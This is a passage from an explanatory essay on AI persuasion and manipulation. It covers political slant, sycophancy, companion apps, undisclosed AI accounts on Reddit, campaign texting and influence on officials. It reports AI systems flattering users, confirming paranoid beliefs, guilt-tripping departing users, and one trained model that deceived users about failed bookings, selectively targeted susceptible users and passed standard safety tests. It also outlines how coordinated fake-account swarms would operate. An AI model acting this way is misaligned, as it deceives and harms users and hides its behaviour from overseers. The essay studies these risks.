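The result is fragile, though. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect on any group. The comparison was also with Wikipedia, which has its own editorial habits, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o left people slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, not that it left them more liberal than a neutral account would. The team tested readers on only two events, although GPT-4o's summaries of many similar events also had a liberal framing. Daniel Karell says in the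 AlphaGalileo press release *AI's hidden bias* that the modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, and the effect might equally level off after the first few answers.

Unplanned slants can also reach people who never use AI, through what its users write. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and another 11,091 people judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. With AI help, writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. Many writers objected to these changes but preferred the AI version, even when they knew about the distortions. In a further test, readers found the AI's text more persuasive when it distorted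 more. The researchers trained models that distorted less, but users were less willing to accept the text, so a developer who corrects the problem may make its product less popular.

### Steering by owners, advertisers and outsiders

The owner of a chatbot can steer it by editing the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which users normally don't see. Two public examples in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. Shu and colleagues recount that by July it was producing racist and antisemitic material after a change that permitted "politically incorrect" claims. People noticed both changes because the output was extreme. They probably wouldn't have noticed an instruction to mention a policy's drawbacks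 before its benefits.

A less conspicuous bias can still influence people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. It shifted the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. This may be because a suggestion for the next few words doesn't look like somebody else's argument. A neutral assistant would be hard to build. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of a similar tool, points out that any assistant must favour some framings, examples or arguments over others.

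Advertisers can pay for influence over what a chatbot recommends. Users can ignore a labelled advert next to an answer, but they can't easily separate a paid recommendation from the advice around it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used an experimental shop to show how well such promotion can work. To find out how much advertising changes commercial chatbots' answers, researchers would need to compare answers with and without it, and the companies are best placed to do this.

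Outsiders can change a chatbot's answers without access to the model by changing the text it draws on. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a transport board in the Denver area. Voters were using chatbots that had no information about his race, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a website about elections, to get the race listed there. A consultant in the same report advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Jordan Haines, whose organisation built a tool for tracking what chatbots say about candidates, believes that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers, though he offers no measurement. The Denver candidate probably left voters better informed. But a campaign could plant slanted material in the same places,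 and a voter reading the chatbot's answer would not know that a campaign had written the source.

### How rewarding approval teaches a model to flatter

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can turn it into something worse. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

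1. The model talks to thousands of simulated users, played by other AI models.
2. The simulated users rate its replies, and the researchers turn the best and worst ratings into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the popular ones more likely and replies like the unpopular ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model talks to users again.

Honesty and the user's interests affect this loop only through the ratings. Suppose a user says he wants to start drinking again. By chance, one of the model's replies is slightly more indulgent than the others, and he rates it highest. The next version of the model gives more replies like it, and some go a little further. Within a few rounds, the Llama model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.

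In another scenario, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure themselves and gave poor ratings when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage users from travelling by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy scenario reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and treat everyone else properly, because this earned the most approval. It recognised susceptible users from their descriptions of themselves, even in a version of the experiment that did not call them gullible.

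Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the manipulation, as the selectively manipulative model scored no worse than the original. Including safety examples as up to 75% of the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When a second AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

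The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows what training on feedback can do if such people exist, but not how many there are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that OpenAI said this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

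*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released the model because users in comparison trials liked it, although some testers had thought it seemed slightly "off". User approval was a poor check for sycophancy because it had helped to cause the problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire to measure sycophancy, found that people responded well to one of its components, excitement, but not to obsequiousness, so an enthusiastic chatbot may just seem friendly to them.

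### Where sycophancy comes from, and how common it is in 2026

Sycophancy has sources other than user feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. After learning only from general text and from example answers that developers had selected, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results don't rule out that the signal OpenAI added increased sycophancy, because the open models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, not from the ratings of people using a product.

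People's preference for agreeable answers is also less consistent than the usual explanation assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three sets of human choices between AI answers. People chose the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and often when the user was right. When a user made an invalid moral claim, however, voters on a public comparison website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of whom to ask may therefore affect how much flattery a model learns.

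Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that models were responding to information about the user. When no profile was given, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it.

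The users were invented, so these percentages don't show how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. An AI judge also scored the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) relays the concern that researchers usually don't check such judges against human perception, and notes that phrasing a message as a question instead of a claim can change the result substantially. The Meta team did check its judge, which agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. The large gap between the best and worst models is more informative than any single rate, because it shows that developers can nearly eliminate this behaviour, at least on a test like this.

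### Companion apps and the user who says goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. In their abstract, they call the goodbyes "real farewells", although no customers sent them.

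On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something he would miss, or implied that his leaving would hurt them. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. These percentages apply only to conversations in which the user says goodbye, which made up between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations in three other chatbot datasets.

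De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics also kept people longer, but had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

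Many of these people noticed the pressure, and one asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. But users of a real app can't see where the pressure comes from. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the other apps to what the companies designed them for, but their audit can't confirm this. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so a clingy reply could come from a user's taste, the model's training or an instruction by the company.

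### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depended on their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. They separately looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

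| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
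| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software. If every chatbot behaved like Claude, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, but that assumption is untested.

In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude agreed too readily more often than it made things up, which was rare. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude emphatically told them they were right. When they returned with larger suspicions, Claude confirmed those too. A few users went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators, and most of those who adopted such beliefs expressed no regret. Other users sent partners or relatives messages written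 by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Those who had adopted distorted beliefs were also more positive than average, whereas those who had acted against their values were much less positive. These real-world ratings support part of what Williams and colleagues simulated, because they suggest that approval can reward a model for misleading people who don't realise they have been misled. But developers don't have to train models on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, and it neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

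Many users had asked Claude to write their messages or make their decisions, so these are not rates of manipulation. The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and would have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. Ratings from late 2024 to late 2025 suggest that disempowerment potential became more common, but the researchers can't tell whether the models changed or the people giving feedback did.

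### AI accounts that pose as people

Unlike users of Claude, people on an online forum may not know that they are talking to an AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Some posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

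In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. This is weak evidence of how persuasive such accounts would be elsewhere, because people on this forum had asked for counterarguments, and the human commenters were volunteers who may have put little effort into each reply. The experiment is better evidence that the deception is hard to spot, since the forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them after the experiment had ended.

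Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers argued that disclosure would have spoiled the experiment and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. But people had discussed sexual violence with an invented survivor, which is a process harm even if nobody changed their mind. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. An operator with worse motives could run many such accounts to make an unpopular opinion look common.

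### Whether manipulation requires intent

The Zurich researchers intended readers to believe that the accounts belonged to people, which is deception by any definition. When a model has learned from users' ratings to encourage a drinker to drink, it is harder to say who is manipulating him.

One legal reading, in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, implies that nobody is responsible when a model manipulates users without anyone at the company having intended it. This protects developers from blame for accidents, but it also gives them a reason not to find out what their models have learned in training.

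Another answer is to look for the intention in the model. Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to users. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. If a person wrote this, it would be evidence of paternalistic manipulation. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, and the researchers suspect that training had taught this model to justify whatever earned a reward.

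On Klenk's account, the influence is manipulative even if nobody intended it, because training selected the replies for approval rather than for the reasons they give. But as far as anyone knows, nobody selected GPT-4o's slant on the Seattle strike for its effect on readers. The slant is more like a biased textbook, which can mislead a whole class without manipulating anyone, and which the publisher should still correct.

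If intent is not required, responsibility depends more on who could have foreseen the effect and who could have prevented it. Developers choose the training data and decide how much a thumbs-up counts. Yang and colleagues object that blaming human preferences for sycophancy shifts responsibility onto users, even though developers tend to gain when flattery keeps people engaged. Since April 2025, a developer who trains on users' ratings can hardly claim that sycophancy was unforeseeable. Users share some responsibility, since many in the Claude conversations were looking for agreement. But someone who asks a chatbot whether she is imagining that her family is spying on her has not asked it to confirm her suspicion.

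## From one conversation to a whole population, and to people in power

A chatbot could change the mind of everyone who talked to it and still leave public opinion where it was, if hardly anyone talked to it. Four quantities connect an experiment to a population:

net shift = (reach × effect per person reached × share that lasts until the decision) − opposing influence

*Reach* is the share of the population that receives the persuasion attempt. In an experiment it is close to 100%, because the researchers pay people to take part. Persuasion experiments report the *effect per person reached*. Multiplying the two gives the average change across everybody, including people who never heard the argument. Political scientists have long separated receiving a message from accepting it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues,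 2025) applied the distinction to chatbots.

The *share that lasts* matters because an election happens on a fixed day, and it depends on how researchers measure the effect. In December 2024 Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. On a five-point scale, the average effect shrank from 0.363 points to 0.206 over five weeks, so 57% of it remained. The effect on the share of people who supported the policy, a measure closer to a vote, shrank from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40% remained.

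*Opposing influence* is whatever pulls people the other way, such as a rival campaign, a newspaper or a sceptical sister, and it can be strong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Outside an experiment, though, a correction helps only the people who see it.

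The equation leaves out people who pass on what they have heard. Costello and colleagues also tested this by asking participants to write mock social media posts after the conversation. People whom the AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory wrote considerably better posts, while arguing people into one had little effect on their posts. If that holds elsewhere, word of mouth would spread corrections more than falsehoods.

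### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in passing

Nearly all the evidence on effects comes from conversations that researchers set up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Yale University political scientist Joshua Kalla instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for two months, randomly assigning them to three groups. The first group's chatbot argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second group used the unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

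Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. An effect of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it, and an effect of 0.034 would move them above about 51%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

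These figures can go straight into the equation, and only reach has to be guessed. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters into an open conversation, while the owner of a popular assistant slants the answers that 30% of voters receive.

| Scenario | Reach | Effect (points) | Share that lasts | Opposing influence (points) | Net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversations just before the vote | 1% | 21 | All | None | 0.21 |
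| The same conversations a month earlier | 1% | 21 | A third | None | 0.07 |
| Open conversations just before the vote, with a rival reaching 0.8% the same way | 1% | 21 | All | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Stealth in an assistant, up to the day of the vote | 30% | 1 | All | None | 0.30 |

In an electorate of 50 million, a shift of 0.21 percentage points is 105,000 people and a shift of 0.30 points is 150,000. So the weak method can shift more people than the strong one if it is built into something people already use. Its effect also doesn't have to last a month, because the method can stay in use until polling day. But either shift would change the result only in a very close contest.

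The stealth figure is uncertain. Because "1 point" is a rounded number, the result in the last row could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45 from rounding alone. Measured in standard deviations, the open conversation was about 11 times as effective as stealth rather than 21 times, which would put the stealth effect nearer 2 points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a comparison between two of them would usually be between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect of stealth could therefore be zero, or two or three times what Kalla measured.

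Both rows may also overstate what a campaign could achieve. Kalla's stealth chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so everyone had room to move toward its position. A campaign argues for one side, and in an evenly divided country half of the people it reaches already agree with it.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for chatbots that wait for a subject to come up. An average shift of 0.034 could result from everyone hearing a few weak hints, or from one user in ten bringing up the policy and moving by 0.34, almost as far as in the open conversation. In the second case, the chatbot argued well but rarely had the chance. It would have many more chances with a subject that people ask about constantly, such as whom to vote for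 in the week before an election.

One experiment on one economic policy with one custom-built chatbot can't show how a newer model would do, what would happen over two years instead of two months, or what happens when several sources agree. Kalla's participants could hear one thing from the chatbot and something else from everyone around them. If their search results and social media feeds had all leaned the same way as the chatbot, there would have been less opposing influence to offset the chatbot's effect.

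### What it costs to get people talking

The guess of 1% for open conversations was about right. During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI agents to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one firm's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 AI conversations, or 1.2 for every 100 texts. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports similar numbers from Vector Political, which had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

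In most cases a person writes the opening text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI draws on campaign-approved material and can answer within 30 seconds, in any language. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told KERA that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would be 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. His reply rate is hard to reconcile with his firm's count of conversations unless many people received several texts or the firm counts only longer exchanges. The figures also come from a company that sells the service.

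If all 35,000 of the conversations that CBS News describes had worked as well as Kalla's open one, they would have changed the position of about 7,350 people on the issue. The real number is presumably lower, because not all of these conversations were attempts to persuade. Campaigns also use the agents to record what voters care about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News that he used them so that people would feel heard.

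Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of persuading people with a chatbot. They recruited people to talk to a chatbot in three ways and assumed that each conversation would produce a lasting shift of 5 percentage points, as in their earlier experiment. For comparison, they priced YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded | How many people it could persuade |
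|---|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 | No separate estimate |
| The same kind of advert with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, if it reached 130 million adults |
| Paying members of Prolific, a survey site | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, the whole US membership |
| YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

In the first row, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and adverts cost the other $3.63. AI has made the conversation itself almost free, but it has done much less to reduce the cost of finding someone who wants to listen. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advert on Meta, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues suspect that even this rate is high, because people respond better to adverts from a university.

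The headline figures, which can make chatbots look like a cheaper way to persuade than adverts, rest on very different assumptions about the two methods. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% for adverts, but assumed that 100% of the chatbot's effect would survive. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, repeats the headline figures (with $75 as the upper figure) as a sign that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory.

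With the median answer, the YouTube adverts would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, the chatbot would cost between $340 and $530 per person. The price of the adverts is uncertain too. Chen and colleagues used the $50 per thousand views that campaign professionals quoted from the 2024 election, but according to Google's own data the price was between $2.70 and $8.10. At Google's prices, the adverts are cheaper than the chatbot even if only 1% of their effect survives. Chen and colleagues are open about both assumptions and call the exercise a way of setting bounds. It shows little more than that chatbots weren't obviously a bargain in early 2025.

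In the 2025 experiments, the chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign advert. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A model that persuades twice as many of the people it talks to halves the cost per person persuaded, but the campaign still has to find people for it to talk to.

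The people Chen and colleagues counted as persuaded said in a survey that they supported a policy, but they may not vote accordingly. Even for the experiments that asked people how they would vote, David Rand cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

### The dispute over missing effects

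In October 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general. By June 2026 AI models were beating debating champions in experiments. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency really has such a tool, its effects should be visible by now, but that they are not.

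He starts with the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it Republican money. Republicans lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the adverts had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. He says AI texting did no better, citing one campaign's report that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied.

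Covert foreign operations have also done badly. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread to real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because other people weren't replying. Tadepalli's explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments, because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default.

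Simon makes a similar argument, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard one. Linch (2026) weighs the same two bodies of evidence in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, and trusts the real-world evidence more. Linch's best guess is that AI is, overall, more persuasive than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional.

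The midterms are weaker evidence than they look. Adverts with AI-generated pictures don't answer objections or supply 25 facts in a conversation, so we can learn little from their failure about models that do. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes some of these adverts, including one that showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Researchers and strategists thought many of the adverts were too absurd to believe and might have struck voters as manipulative. We also don't know how Republicans would have done without them.

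A bigger difficulty is that nobody could detect effects of a realistic size in an election result. The worked example above gave shifts of 0.2 or 0.3 points, which a polling error of four points would easily hide. Even a proper experiment would need about 600,000 voters in each of two groups to reliably detect a shift of a quarter of a point. The lack of a visible swing is therefore good evidence that AI did not move the electorate by several points, but almost no evidence about whether it moved a few hundred thousand people. Tadepalli seems to be right to reject the claim that AI persuasion is already transforming politics.

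Influence is even harder to detect when somebody wants to hide it. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that people who were targeted have an incentive to keep quiet. Researchers also depend on social media companies for data, and private messaging apps are harder to track than public posts. Poor detection is a fair explanation for some missing evidence, but using it to explain every absence of evidence would make the argument impossible to disprove.

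The simplest reply to the sceptical case is that adoption is still at an early stage, and further elections will test this. Spending on AI-generated adverts was about $50,000 in 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Convos, an AI texting company, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half of that by July. Most voters therefore can't have had a conversation with a campaign's AI in 2026. If campaigns adopt these tools widely by 2028 and still find no effect in their own randomised tests, the sceptical case will be much stronger.

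The Reddit experiment by the Zurich researchers is the main exception to the pattern of success in the laboratory and failure outside it. Linch points out that OpenAI's contractors had rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from the same forum, while the covert accounts on the live forum reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. But users go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention first.

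### Influence through an assistant people already use

Tadepalli considers only direct communication, because that is what the experiments measure. He leaves out other kinds of influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. But an assistant that people consult about an election avoids the difficulty he and Simon describe, since the user starts the conversation.

Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the write-up of the Princeton audit. Those figures may leave out AI summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans say they come across at least sometimes. If Kalla's 1-point effect applied to everyone who used AI this way, the average shift across all US adults would be 0.08 points at 8% use and 0.40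 points at 40%.

Some of these people also ask chatbots to help them choose a candidate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, a newspaper report in Arabic, describes a Yale study carried out in October 2026 in 35 states with Senate races. Of the study's roughly 2,500 participants, who all used chatbots at least weekly, 36% asked for such help. When users asked for a recommendation without giving their views, only Grok named a candidate with some regularity, in 14% of conversations. When users explained their views, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

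This does not necessarily contradict the Princeton audit, in which ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a candidate. The Princeton team sent fixed questions, while the Yale participants talked as they normally would and told the chatbot what they cared about. The Yale team did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased. A recommendation that correctly matches someone's views to a candidate is a service, so the 79% measures the opportunity for whoever controls the assistant to influence voters, rather than harm.

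Many regular users themselves start conversations with chatbots about how to vote, which somewhat weakens Kalla's conclusion. A chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation, but the ones users start are closer to Kalla's open conversation than to his stealth one.

The slight slant towards each user's own party that the Princeton team found would hardly register in the equation. Even if it moved readers, Democrats would shift one way and Republicans the other, so the net shift would be about zero although the two groups had moved further apart. Net shift is the right measure of who wins a vote, but it poorly reflects how the voters themselves have changed.

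### Swarms of coordinated accounts

A *swarm* would surround people with accounts that look like other people, whereas a campaign text or an assistant addresses a person one to one. The operator would give a goal to a coordinating program that controls hundreds or thousands of AI accounts. Each account would have its own name, personality and memory, and would spend its first weeks posting about topics such as football or recipes. When the campaign began, one account might complain about a new clinic, several others would report similar experiences in different words, and another would pretend to be a doubter who is gradually persuaded. The program would track which versions drew replies from real people and have the other accounts imitate them.

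Older networks of fake accounts tend to be detectable because they post the same text at the same time. Language models remove that weakness by letting every account say something different. The method also doesn't need anyone to agree to a conversation. Someone scrolling past sees twenty neighbours who seem to share an opinion, and may adjust their idea of what is normal without reading an argument. Text that a swarm posts on public websites could also end up in chatbots' answers, by the same route the Denver candidate used.

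Each part of this is technically plausible, and the Zurich accounts showed that a forum's moderators can miss AI commenters for months. There is less evidence that a coordinated swarm has changed a population's opinions, and the networks uncovered around the 2026 midterms suggest limited influence. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, targeted the US, Israel and France at once with more than 50 fake accounts and more than 150,000 posts, and used over 1,000 bots to boost them. CNA's account includes no evidence that this won over voters, and its experts thought that foreign operations in general had struggled to find an audience. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that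 they changed anyone's mind.

The accounts in these cases mostly pushed out content rather than building relationships and adapting. The cases show that volume alone doesn't produce reach. We don't know whether adaptation would, and this is hard to study because an experiment on a real forum would repeat the deception that got the Zurich team into trouble. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that most small operations fail to reach many people but can do more if an influencer or politician shares their material. On that view, a swarm would only need to be noticed by a few people whom the public already follows, rather than persuade the public itself.

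### When the target is one person in office

The Code of Practice covers "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, and the equation has to change for these decision-makers. The influence reaches only one person, and an average shift of a few points isn't a meaningful measure when a minister either signs an order or doesn't. The risk is instead the probability that the influence changes the decision, multiplied by how much depends on that decision.

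If Chen's optimistic estimate held, an attacker with a million dollars could persuade 20,000 voters at $50 each. The same money could pay for months of preparation to manipulate one regulator, using everything she has said in public. None of the experiments on tailoring tested anything like that level of preparation.

The most obvious way to influence an official is through an AI assistant they already use. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in 2025 that he often consulted AI tools for a second opinion. A slant in a commercial model, whether from training or from its owner, can therefore reach a head of government without an attacker doing anything. Kristersson's remark isn't evidence that anyone has steered him.

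AI can influence officials who don't use chatbots themselves. The agents that text voters also collect their replies, and campaigns use the results to shape their messages. A candidate who reads a summary of 30,000 conversations relies on an AI to select what people care about. If the summary ranks crime above housing, she may change her programme accordingly, and she can't read all the conversations herself to check.

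Impersonation works differently, because it exploits the trust that an official has in someone else. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials described the attempts as unsuccessful. The case shows that someone is willing to try this on senior politicians, but it is little evidence of how often better attempts succeed. A minister who had been fooled would also have good reason not to mention it.

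People in office have defences that most voters lack. They know their subject, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest, but do not prove, that models are least persuasive on subjects people know well. Their advisers, rivals and procedures also act as opposing influences. This protection weakens if everyone in the office uses the same assistant. For example, an adviser who checks a minister's briefing with the model that drafted it adds little independent scrutiny. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further, describing a hypothetical AI that tries to influence a person both directly and through their close allies, constituents and social media feed.

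That scenario is speculation, and there is little measured evidence on decision-makers. Hackenburg, Lin, Akbulut and Kalla all tested members of the public, mostly people taking part in paid studies, so their effect sizes don't carry over to a central banker or a general. A fairer test would give judges or civil servants the same case file with AI advice slanted one way or the other, and compare their decisions. Even a small difference would matter more than it does in Kalla's experiment, because a minister's decision isn't averaged with those of 50 million other people.

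## How harmful manipulation differs from disinformation and fraud

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Fraud is taking money or property by deceit. Newspapers, courts and banks have long-standing ways of dealing with both. Harmful manipulation overlaps with them, but it can also happen when every statement is true and nobody steals anything.

Suppose a retired nurse has £20,000 and is thinking of buying bonds from a property company. The bonds are legal and pay 8% a year, but she can't withdraw her money for five years, and no compensation scheme will repay her if the company fails. A news story she sees on social media, falsely claiming that the government has guaranteed the bonds, is disinformation. If a man who once texted her by mistake, and has been chatting with her warmly for six weeks, offers to buy the bonds on her behalf and keeps the money,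 he has committed fraud.

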